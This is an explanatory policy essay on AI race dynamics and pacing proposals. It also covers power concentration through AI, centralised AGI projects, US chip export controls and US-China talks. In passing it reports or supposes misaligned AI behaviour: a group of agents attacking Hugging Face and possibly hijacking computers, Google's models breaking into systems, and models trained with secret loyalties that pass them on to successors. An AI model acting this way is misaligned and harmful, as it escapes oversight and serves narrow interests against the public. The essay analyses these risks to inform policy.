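A developer that decides alone bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it requires three times the group's 0.0025, or 0.0075. It also cares about the prize, which adds 0.075. This is the product of the sensitivity of the odds to a month's lead (0.075), the number of rivals (2), and the prize's share of everything at stake (0.5). The total is 0.0825, or 33 times what the group would require.

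| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
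| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan keeps the 18 months and the 75% from the single-developer model, assumes the 50% share, and sets the sensitivity of the odds so that racing developers would choose that share. The model shows what would follow if such a race were under way but does not predict that one will happen.

The common rule almost stops capability research, but the takeoff still ends within six years because the developers' compute doubles every six months, making it nearly 2,900 times as large by month 69. Chip production is unlikely to grow that fast. With slower growth, such a small research share would take much longer to produce the same AI. The version that limits the delay to 12 months is closer to what a government might try, and it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

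More safety research helps much less than a common rule on speed. If every developer must use 25% of its compute for safety, the racing developers raise their capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75.0% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%. The increase to 75% is hard to take literally because it leaves no compute for customers. The developers in Gan's model don't count revenue during the takeoff, but real developers need it to pay their bills.

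The direction of the effect is easier to believe. If safety research were 25% more productive and developers kept their original pace, the risk would fall to 63%, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

### What one developer can achieve alone

Suppose one of Gan's three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06% and lets its rivals respond as they like. The rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is only 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

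Even this reduction is mostly in the risk from the restrained developer's own models. If its rivals had not reacted, the risk would have been about 61%, so their slowing accounts for only four of the 18 points. A developer whose systems were already much safer than its rivals' would reduce the risk less by holding back.

Gan does not report what happens when a very careful developer joins, but the published figures allow a rough calculation. The calculation assumes that each developer adds a fixed amount of danger at a given pace, whereas the table assumes that two developers together are as dangerous as three. Two developers would use about 35% of their compute for capability research, and the total risk would be about 56%. If a third developer with perfectly safe models joined, the first two would raise that share to 50%, and the total risk would rise to about 60%.

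By this calculation, the careful developer makes the world more dangerous by joining the race unless it also makes its rivals safer. Reducing their hazard by only about a tenth would cancel the harm, though the reduction would have to be somewhat larger if safer methods encouraged rivals to go faster. Publishing one widely useful safety technique might be enough. The case for joining therefore depends on whether rivals adopt the careful developer's methods, and Amodei's stories about recruits are only weak evidence that they do.

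The model doesn't work for every plausible takeoff length. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no sensitivity of the odds makes racing developers choose a 50% research share. Some of the forecasts Gan cites are that short, since their medians range from 9 to 18 months. In that case, Gan keeps the original sensitivity, and the developers race harder, using 95% of their compute for capability research.

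The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Impatience and the small share of the danger that each developer bears would then push research above 50%, even without a prize for speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were that low, at 5% to 10%. If the chance is 25%, the model still works, but a common rule lowers the risk by only 21 points, to about 4%, compared with 69 points in the main scenario.

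### The fear that someone else will deploy first

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a bleaker answer, because it assumes that waiting protects nobody. Suppose deploying AGI costs 10 and has an 80% chance of going well. If it goes well, the first developer to deploy gets a prize and the other gets nothing. If it goes badly, both lose 100. The expected loss of 20 is the same for both, so it cancels out, as in the earlier example of firms that race towards a likely catastrophe. Each developer would rather lead if the prize exceeds 12.5, because 80% of the prize is then more than the cost of 10.

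Deployment is worth it in its own right only if 80% of the prize covers both the cost and the expected loss, which requires a prize of at least 37.5. For prizes between 12.5 and 37.5, a developer deploys even though it expects to lose, and the paper calls this range the "suicide region". If a disaster cost 1,000 instead of 100, the top of the range would rise to 262.5 and the bottom would stay at 12.5.

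A careful developer can be even more eager to go first. Suppose it believes that its rival has only a 75% chance of success. The expected loss from following rises from 20 to 25, which makes leading 5 more attractive, and the developer deploys at a prize of 6.25. If a disaster would mean a loss of 200, it deploys first even for no prize. The paper calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". The motive grows with the developer's fear of a catastrophe, even if the developer is wrong about being safer. Two rivals could both have this motive, although at most one would be right about being the safer developer.

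The paper counts the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among its examples. Amodei, however, writes that Anthropic is trying to set an example for the industry, not to finish a safe system before a rival finishes an unsafe one. But he makes a similar argument about countries when he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result mainly because a leader in their model can reduce the danger by holding back, which stops the frontier from moving at least until the follower catches up. In the preemption model, the rival deploys anyway. Which model fits better depends on how far ahead the careful developer is. If several companies are within weeks of one another, one company's restraint barely delays the frontier. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely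 more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lead of that size allows only a little time for caution.

### What happened when people asked the industry to slow down

Calls to pause AI development go back to at least 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. They were asking for a means of common restraint, the approach that works best in Gan's model.

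Amodei followed in September, arguing that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk.

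He proposed three steps, starting with outside evaluators embedded in every frontier company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would later seek agreement with authoritarian states. He noted that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily, because laws take time.

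Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support for a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that, in the model, the accord would not slow the race because each developer would still gain as much from going faster.

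That conclusion follows almost directly from Gan's assumptions, and it leaves out one way the accord might help. Auditors who see a company's internal models could reassure its rivals that it isn't secretly racing ahead, and pacing depends on that reassurance in Fudenberg and Koh's model. However, the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may never learn what the auditors found.

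Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to slow development after September but kept releasing frontier models, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. The companies replied that they had promised to moderate their pace, not to stop. The releases don't prove that either company broke its promise, because a promise to slow down that sets no numerical limit commits a company to very little.

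Amodei's November essay is more specific. It proposes laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before new models can help build their successors, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's self-imposed waiting period is far shorter, at 14 days.

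If a takeoff passed through four new frontier models, a number chosen only for illustration, a 14-day wait for each would add at most 56 days in total, while a wait of 60 to 90 days for each would add at most 8 to 12 months. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could continue the research during the waits. Still, the longer waits approach the 12-month limit in Gan's table, and a law would apply to every American developer at once.

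Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" in such a close race. In Gan's model, a developer that finishes six weeks after two equal rivals still has a 31% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three finish together. The model's estimate of the effect of delay is based on an assumed race rather than market data, so it is weak evidence that Amodei exaggerates. But if the model is roughly right, a careful developer can delay briefly without losing much, and would need much longer delays to reduce the danger significantly.

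The next attempt at binding rules will probably come from Congress, where Democrats are due to take control of both houses in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to face resistance from the White House. Some of them want to go further than Amodei. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

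### Does pacing protect the companies that are already ahead?

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want regulation because it would keep competitors out. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that the leading companies can afford large legal teams and would end up writing the rules themselves. He adds that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it.

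The parts of Amodei's proposal would affect competition differently. A speed limit on the most advanced models slows the leaders and lets others catch up. Audits and risk assessments are more likely to protect incumbents, because much of their cost doesn't depend on the size of the company. At a hypothetical cost of $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its current revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. A law that exempted companies whose models are far from the frontier would spare most start-ups, but not one about to become a serious rival to the leaders.

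Self-interest doesn't make the safety argument wrong, and in Gan's model safety and self-interest align. The common rule maximizes the developers' joint payoff, and the model ignores what customers would lose by waiting for better AI. The model also implies that two developers are safer than three, so a rule that kept newcomers out could both protect incumbents and lower the risk of catastrophe.

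Gan also describes a way to slow the race that would not favour incumbents. If every developer immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies would keep some findings secret or publish them late, and foreign rivals could use whatever they did publish. The leading companies would also lose their advantage, and none of them has proposed such a scheme. Their own proposals would leave a few companies in control of the most capable AI, which is reassuring only if those companies can be trusted with it.

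## What danger remains if AI obeys the few who control it?

Altman fears that control of AI could end up in too few hands, according to Wheatley's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026). That could happen even if every safety measure worked, so that AI systems did what their owners intended and nobody stole them. The owners would then have a huge workforce that never refuses an order, and the danger would be in what they order it to do.

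*PowerBench* (2026), a test of how far language models help users who want to shift power, cites a definition of extreme power concentration with three conditions: a few people gain power (acquisition), others lose it (disempowerment), and the few make the change last (entrenchment). A company could become enormously rich without meeting the last two conditions.

### How AI workers could replace human cooperation

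Rulers and business leaders need other people to carry out their plans. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers and officials to go along with it, and any of them can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this obstacle, even in established democracies, because it could do these people's work.

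If a hypothetical plot needs 500 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance rises to 0.99^20, or about 82%. Real conspirators influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but a smaller plot is still much easier to hide.

The size of a group's AI workforce depends on how many chips it has. By the earlier estimate, a tenth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 could run about 870,000 copies of a model. Opponents with the same model but a thousandth as many chips could run about 870.

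The owner may also have a better model than anyone else. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that the top few companies are within a few months of one another, but thinks an intelligence explosion could make the situation much more precarious. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a three-month lead would amount to two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

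Finally, the leader can spend its profits on more compute. This widens its advantage, though probably too slowly to matter much in a short takeoff.

### Who could seize power, and how

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. In the most open, a head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that AI also greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveilling a population.

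A developer's leaders could also give AI systems a secret loyalty. An army might buy robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government. If such systems helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to them.

A small group could also keep the most capable models for itself. With superhuman help in hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, it might gain power step by step until it could stage a coup. The first step would be quite ordinary, since developers already keep some models internal for months.

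*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by an author who posts as nonplus, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and alignment succeeds. The estimate combines gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, so the total deserves little weight, but the breakdown is more useful. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, because a company has to get past its own government.

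The obstacles and the safeguards depend on who controls the AI:

| Who controls it | Main obstacle to seizing power | Most relevant safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A company's leaders | Their own government, which has an army | Audits for secret loyalties, shared control over access to the best models |
| A head of government | Courts, legislators, and people who can refuse orders | AI that refuses illegal orders, several independent suppliers |
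| A joint project of several states | Disagreement among the members | Divided voting power, a time limit on the project's authority |

Safeguards against a company's leaders are still weak. The White House accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive the reports, as Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*. An auditor who reports to the board is of limited use if the board is loyal to the chief executive.

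Anthropic's policies forbid helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately, according to *PowerBench*. Such a rule can stop a customer, but it won't stop the developer's own leaders if they can secretly train a model without it, or a government that obtains a version without it for its army. Control over training therefore matters as much as what the public model refuses to do.

Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) proposes that each frontier developer use at least 75% of its compute to serve businesses, researchers and the public. That would spread the benefits more widely and leave developers less compute for private use. But 25% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 could still run about 2.2 million copies of an AI, and a company planning a coup could take back the other 75% within hours.

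### Gaining power without a coup

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a slower route that nobody needs to plan, which Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, presents as an unlikely worst case. In this scenario, the American government is afraid of falling behind China and desperate for economic growth, so it exempts AI developers from rules on land, energy and data. It then helps to finance them, limits competition between them and protects their models from spies. State backing lets the favoured companies raise money cheaply, so they can buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and firms that build products with AI.

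Other businesses could become dependent on the few companies that control AI. Suppose a firm replaces an accounting department that costs $10 million a year with AI that costs $2 million. Once the accountants have gone, a sole supplier could raise its price to almost $10 million before the firm would prefer to hire people again. It could charge even more for a while if recruiting and training a new department were expensive. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A rival offering an equally good model for $3 million would keep the price near $3 million plus the cost of switching.

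Competition therefore matters a great deal, and the market is already concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Three suppliers can still undercut one another, but Carvalho thinks they could easily collude if the government limited the number of suppliers and relaxed competition law. AI companies have asked for an exemption from that law so they can cooperate on safety, which Townhall calls dubious. A narrow exemption could let them agree on safety tests but not prices.

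A dominant supplier could also punish a company by refusing to serve it or by secretly giving it a worse model. Carvalho extends this to countries. If a country's offices ran on American AI, American companies could cause the equivalent of a national strike by withdrawing their services.

Governments might lose revenue just as more people need support. If a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages and AI halves total wages, it loses 30% of its revenue. The government could tax the AI companies' profits instead, but Carvalho expects the companies to demand influence over public spending in return. Foreign governments would find those profits even harder to tax, because the companies can move them to tax havens.

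The most troubling part of Carvalho's argument is that AI owners might not need the public, even if many of them competed. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites shared wealth and political power partly because they feared unrest and needed workers. If AI and robots did the work and helped to suppress dissent, elites would have less reason to fund schools or tolerate elections.

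### What stands in the way

Rivals could use their own AI to expose or resist a seizure of power, but having more developers also means more people might attempt one. Suppose each developer's leader has a 10% chance of trying. If the leader of a sole developer would succeed half the time, the risk of a successful seizure is 5%. With three developers whose leaders act independently, the risk falls to about 3% if rivals reduce each attempt's chance of success to 10%, but rises to about 7% if they reduce it only to 25%. In this example, three developers are safer than one only if competition cuts each attempt's chance of success by at least about two thirds.

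Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give outsiders some protection from a supplier that raises prices or cuts them off. But they lag behind the best private models, and people still need chips to run them. Carvalho allows that AGI could become cheap to build and run, which he thinks would greatly reduce the leading companies' power. He wrote just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, inexpensive open model in January 2025. The leading developers now spend far more on compute than they did then, which suggests that they don't expect frontier AI to become cheap.

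Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, argues that the United States has no licensing system for frontier AI and no legal authority to halt dangerous development. New laws could fix that, but people would still have to enforce them. A court can order a president to stop, and the order has force because officials and soldiers usually obey the law. If AI systems replaced them and obeyed only the president, no one would enforce the order. AI could instead strengthen the law if developers trained it to refuse illegal orders from anyone, since nobody could bribe or frighten it.

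AI developers also depend on chips and electricity that other people supply. A government could cut the power to a company's data centres at once. Cutting off new chips would take longer to have an effect, because the old ones would keep working. If a developer expected its compute to double every six months, a year without deliveries would leave it with a quarter of what it had planned. Only other states could put this kind of pressure on a government. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that these states could threaten to restrict chip-making components or go to war unless the leading country shared its models.

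Economic strength also falls far short of political control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts it has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of AI developer to become a de facto world government, because its own government starts with far more military power, can monitor the company, and can take it over.

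That argument is strong for now, but it assumes that the government can act without the company's help. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, observe that public authority increasingly works through privately built systems. Cotra expects that militaries will eventually depend entirely on AI to defend themselves against other countries' AI. A government whose army ran on one company's models would find it hard to seize that company.

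As AI replaces labour, it most weakens the protections that depend on human refusal, such as strikes, resignations, leaks and soldiers who won't fire on a crowd. Rival developers and foreign chip suppliers can remain a check for longer if they stay independent and have enough compute of their own. Even dependence on chip suppliers could end if robots learned to build and run the factories, though the factories would take years to build.

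### Should there be one AGI project?

Having fewer AGI developers may reduce racing, as some of the models discussed earlier imply, but it would give each developer more power. Proposals for a single national AGI project face this tradeoff.

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains how the government might create one without buying any companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government might be able to prevent frontier training anywhere else by reserving the necessary chips for its own project, though whether the law permits this is contested.

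Others want public ownership because they distrust the present owners. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs should not control something as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control and describes calls for it as a recurring response to new information technology. If nonplus is right that most of the danger involves heads of government, nationalisation would transfer power from the present owners to a more dangerous group.

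Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single project would end most racing between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. But the project would also remove the rivals with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. The public would probably get less access to advanced AI, because the project would not need to compete for customers. The project would also be closer to the government than several companies would be.

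Merging would also pool the developers' compute. The five American developers described earlier had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. If the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a merged project could do research about 1.9 times as fast as OpenAI. It could instead use the extra chips for safety research without the risk that a domestic rival would overtake it. Forethought notes that bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might still slow the project down.

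The invented numbers below illustrate what the choice depends on. A seizure of power is possible only if humans keep control of AI, so the total risk is the chance that humans lose control plus the chance that they keep it and someone seizes power.

| Arrangement | Loss of control | Seizure of power, if humans keep control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers race | 20% | 5% | 24% |
| Several developers follow common safety rules | 14% | 5% | 18.3% |
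| One project with weak checks | 12% | 15% | 25.2% |
| One project with strong checks | 12% | 6% | 17.3% |

A single project is safer than an unrestrained race if its chance of a seizure of power stays below about 13.6%, but it is safer than developers under common rules only if that chance stays below 7.2%. The second comparison seems fairer, because a government strong enough to merge its AI companies could probably regulate them.

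The case for one project also weakens as alignment becomes more reliable. If every chance of losing control were a tenth as large, the total risk would be 6.9% for the race and 7.1% for one project with strong checks. If alignment and containment were certain to succeed, only the seizure column would matter, and both versions of the single project would be riskier than several developers.

But the race could make a seizure more likely. It leaves less time to set up checks, and it may end with one company far ahead of the rest. If racing raised the seizure risk from 5% to 8%, the total risk for the race would be 26.4%, which is higher than for one project with weak checks. Forethought tentatively judges that centralisation is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power, but stresses that the answer is very uncertain.

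The danger therefore depends largely on whether a project could have strong checks. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project should exist, but recommends a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or block new training runs. She also recommends internal auditors, a channel for anonymous dissent, rules for emergency pauses, and plans for responding to an attempted power grab from within. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and barring the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media.

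Forethought then asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. Several companies keep one another in check because each wants to survive, whereas a single project would be restrained only by policy, which its leaders could change. A board's refusal to approve a decision would have little effect if those leaders controlled the data centres and the AI systems that guarded them. The checks would need to include people outside the project who could physically cut off its electricity or chips.

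In a 2026 note, Forethought argues that if the first AGI project might become a world government, it should belong to a coalition of several democracies, so that the other members could resist if one government turned authoritarian. This is consistent with Forethought's earlier doubts about centralisation, because the note assumes that one project will dominate anyway.

The note suggests giving each country a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small states don't have disproportionate power. If votes followed population, a country might use AI to create digital citizens and outvote the others. The arrangement would also expire after some years, like the first agreement for Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, so that the members could design a better one. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* drafts a treaty in plain English.

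Such a coalition would leave out China and many other countries, which would have good reason to fear it. Forethought warns that these countries might steal the project's models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project. It therefore recommends offering them major benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. Those guarantees would be hard to make credible if the project was on course to control more military power than any of these countries had.

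## How does competition for compute affect relations between states?

A promise not to abuse future military power is hard to believe, because once a government has that power, nothing forces it or its successors to keep the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Because of it, a state has reason to fear a rival's data centres even if the rival's AI does exactly what its owners want.

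### When waiting looks worse than fighting

If a new technology is about to shift power from one state to another, the state that expects to lose power may attack first. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) cites the political scientist James Fearon for this idea.

Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 15 by going to war. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war today, so fighting is worth 50 − 15 = 35 to either. A expects B's AI to cut A's chance to 10%. B could then get 90 − 15 = 75 by fighting, so it would never concede more than 25. A would therefore do better by attacking now than by taking the best deal it could hope for later. If A's chance would fall only to 30%, B might concede up to 45, and waiting could be the better choice for A.

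A state is tempted to attack when it expects to lose more power (40 points in the first case) than both sides together would lose in a war (30). This depends on the size of the advantage AI would bring, not on whether the AI is aligned. *Against racing to AGI* disputes that the winner of the race would gain a decisive advantage. Nuclear weapons are another reason to doubt that a state would attack. If each side would lose 60 points in a war, no shift in power could justify an attack, unless AI also threatened the weaker side's ability to retaliate.

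The advantage could also be economic. Over ten years, an economy that grows by 10% a year more than doubles in size relative to one that grows by 2% a year. The slower-growing country may also come to depend on the faster-growing one for AI services.

Secrecy makes these fears harder to settle. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it can't show whether the chips inside are running existing models for customers or training a new one. Emery and colleagues cite research by Bas and Coe, who found that the estimated time until a state completes a new weapon predicts preventive war better than whether it is building one. Nobody knows how far any AI project is from superintelligence, so such estimates could be badly wrong and dangerous to act on. During the Manhattan Project, the United States pressed on despite some physicists' safety concerns, partly because it didn't know how close Germany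 was to a bomb. It kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany was clearly losing the war.

### Chip controls

The United States has tried to keep its lead partly by limiting China's access to advanced chips. Its policy has changed direction several times.

| Date | Change | Chinese access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule revises the chip controls and adds controls on the weights of some closed models; the government stops enforcing it in May | Tighter, then looser |
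| April 2025 | Licence requirement halts sales of the H20, which Nvidia designed for China; the government reverses course in July | Tighter, then looser |
| September 2025 | Blacklist extends to firms at least half owned by listed companies; the government suspends this for a year in November | Tighter, then looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Tighter |

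The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these export controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) covers the start of the policy, and its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covers the diffusion rule. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives the terms of the one-year suspension.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows exporters to sell the H200 to China only if the sales won't delay chip deliveries to American customers. Total shipments to China can't exceed half of those to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips.

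American Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of these chips because China is trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But lack of demand can't be the only reason. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, and the Bureau returned the applications without acting on them.

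Many Chinese companies rented chips abroad instead, which the older rules allowed. The November rule targets this practice. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. Linked data centres count as one. Most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence, because the Bureau sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up in China.

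### What the controls have slowed

ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign chips made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. That third was roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Other estimates of the overall share are higher. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* cites one of roughly 30%, and Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, projected a quarter by the end of 2026.

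In ChinaTalk's model, each 10% of this rented compute that the rule stops puts the growth of China's frontier compute a little over a month behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half would put it five to six months behind. ChinaTalk expects a smaller delay in China's AI models, because Chinese developers can learn from American models and might steal their weights.

The rule may stop much less than half, because it exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see. The operator of the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If officials interpret the exemption generously, much of the operator's business could continue. Smuggling is also a problem. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that several Chinese developers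 built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China.

The clearest signs of a slowdown come from the companies. Tencent said it might need longer to develop a future model, and Alibaba said it could scale back its data-centre plans. Both spoke within days of the announcement, so these are forecasts, not measured delays. Earlier experience is also hard to interpret. Amodei says Chinese models have stayed within about a year of American ones, but if DePue is right, their developers relied partly on chips that the controls were supposed to block. That would mean enforcement was weak, and it would still be unclear how much strict enforcement could achieve.

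Delaying China also does not necessarily make the world safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a public race, a bigger lead allows the winner to take more precautions, but a real leader could use the extra months to speed up development. Jensen and colleagues found cases where a large gap pushes the weaker side to take fewer precautions. The Straits Times reports that the curbs are likely to make Chinese companies prioritize domestic chips, which would eventually reduce US influence over China's AI.

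The controls themselves also create a dispute. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November. China could restrict rare earths again, or resume its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Its suspension of that ban was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

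### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments also began to discuss AI risks while they fought over chips. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their Washington summit in September, they scheduled talks for November and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

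A channel for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China might take it for a deliberate attack. But a government can only report incidents it knows about, and Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents at home. Google revealed break-ins by its models after four months, and only when a newspaper asked. If it had told the American government no sooner, the government could not have used the channel to alert China during those months.

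Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced the new chip rule. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. This extends a principle Xi and President Biden agreed on in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, the governments had still not settled the details of the incident channel on the day of the meeting. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States would oppose any "globalist" regulation of it.

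None of these agreements limits compute or the pace of development. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a limit that would preserve the American lead.

### Could threats of sabotage prevent a dash for superintelligence?

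*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project. The rivals could start with covert cyberattacks and, if these failed, go as far as bombing data centres. Since every state can expect this response, none should make such a bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe that the great powers are already in it.

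States deter nuclear attacks by threatening to retaliate afterward, but a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project works only if they can detect the project in time to stop it. Imagine that 5% of large AI projects are secret attempts to build superintelligence, and that spies identify 80% of these but also raise false alarms about 10% of the other projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 40 secret attempts and 95 ordinary projects, so about 70% of the alarms would be false.

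In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that an intelligence explosion would make a poor red line because rivals might recognise it too late, and he favours earlier, clearer limits. His organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence. A supporter of deterrence could reply that a state can act before it is certain, starting with minor sabotage and seeing how its rival responds. This is reasonable, but the more often a state acts on weak evidence, the less its rival gains by holding back. American officials have also struggled to find out who uses American chips in Malaysia, and a secret project inside China would be much harder to observe.

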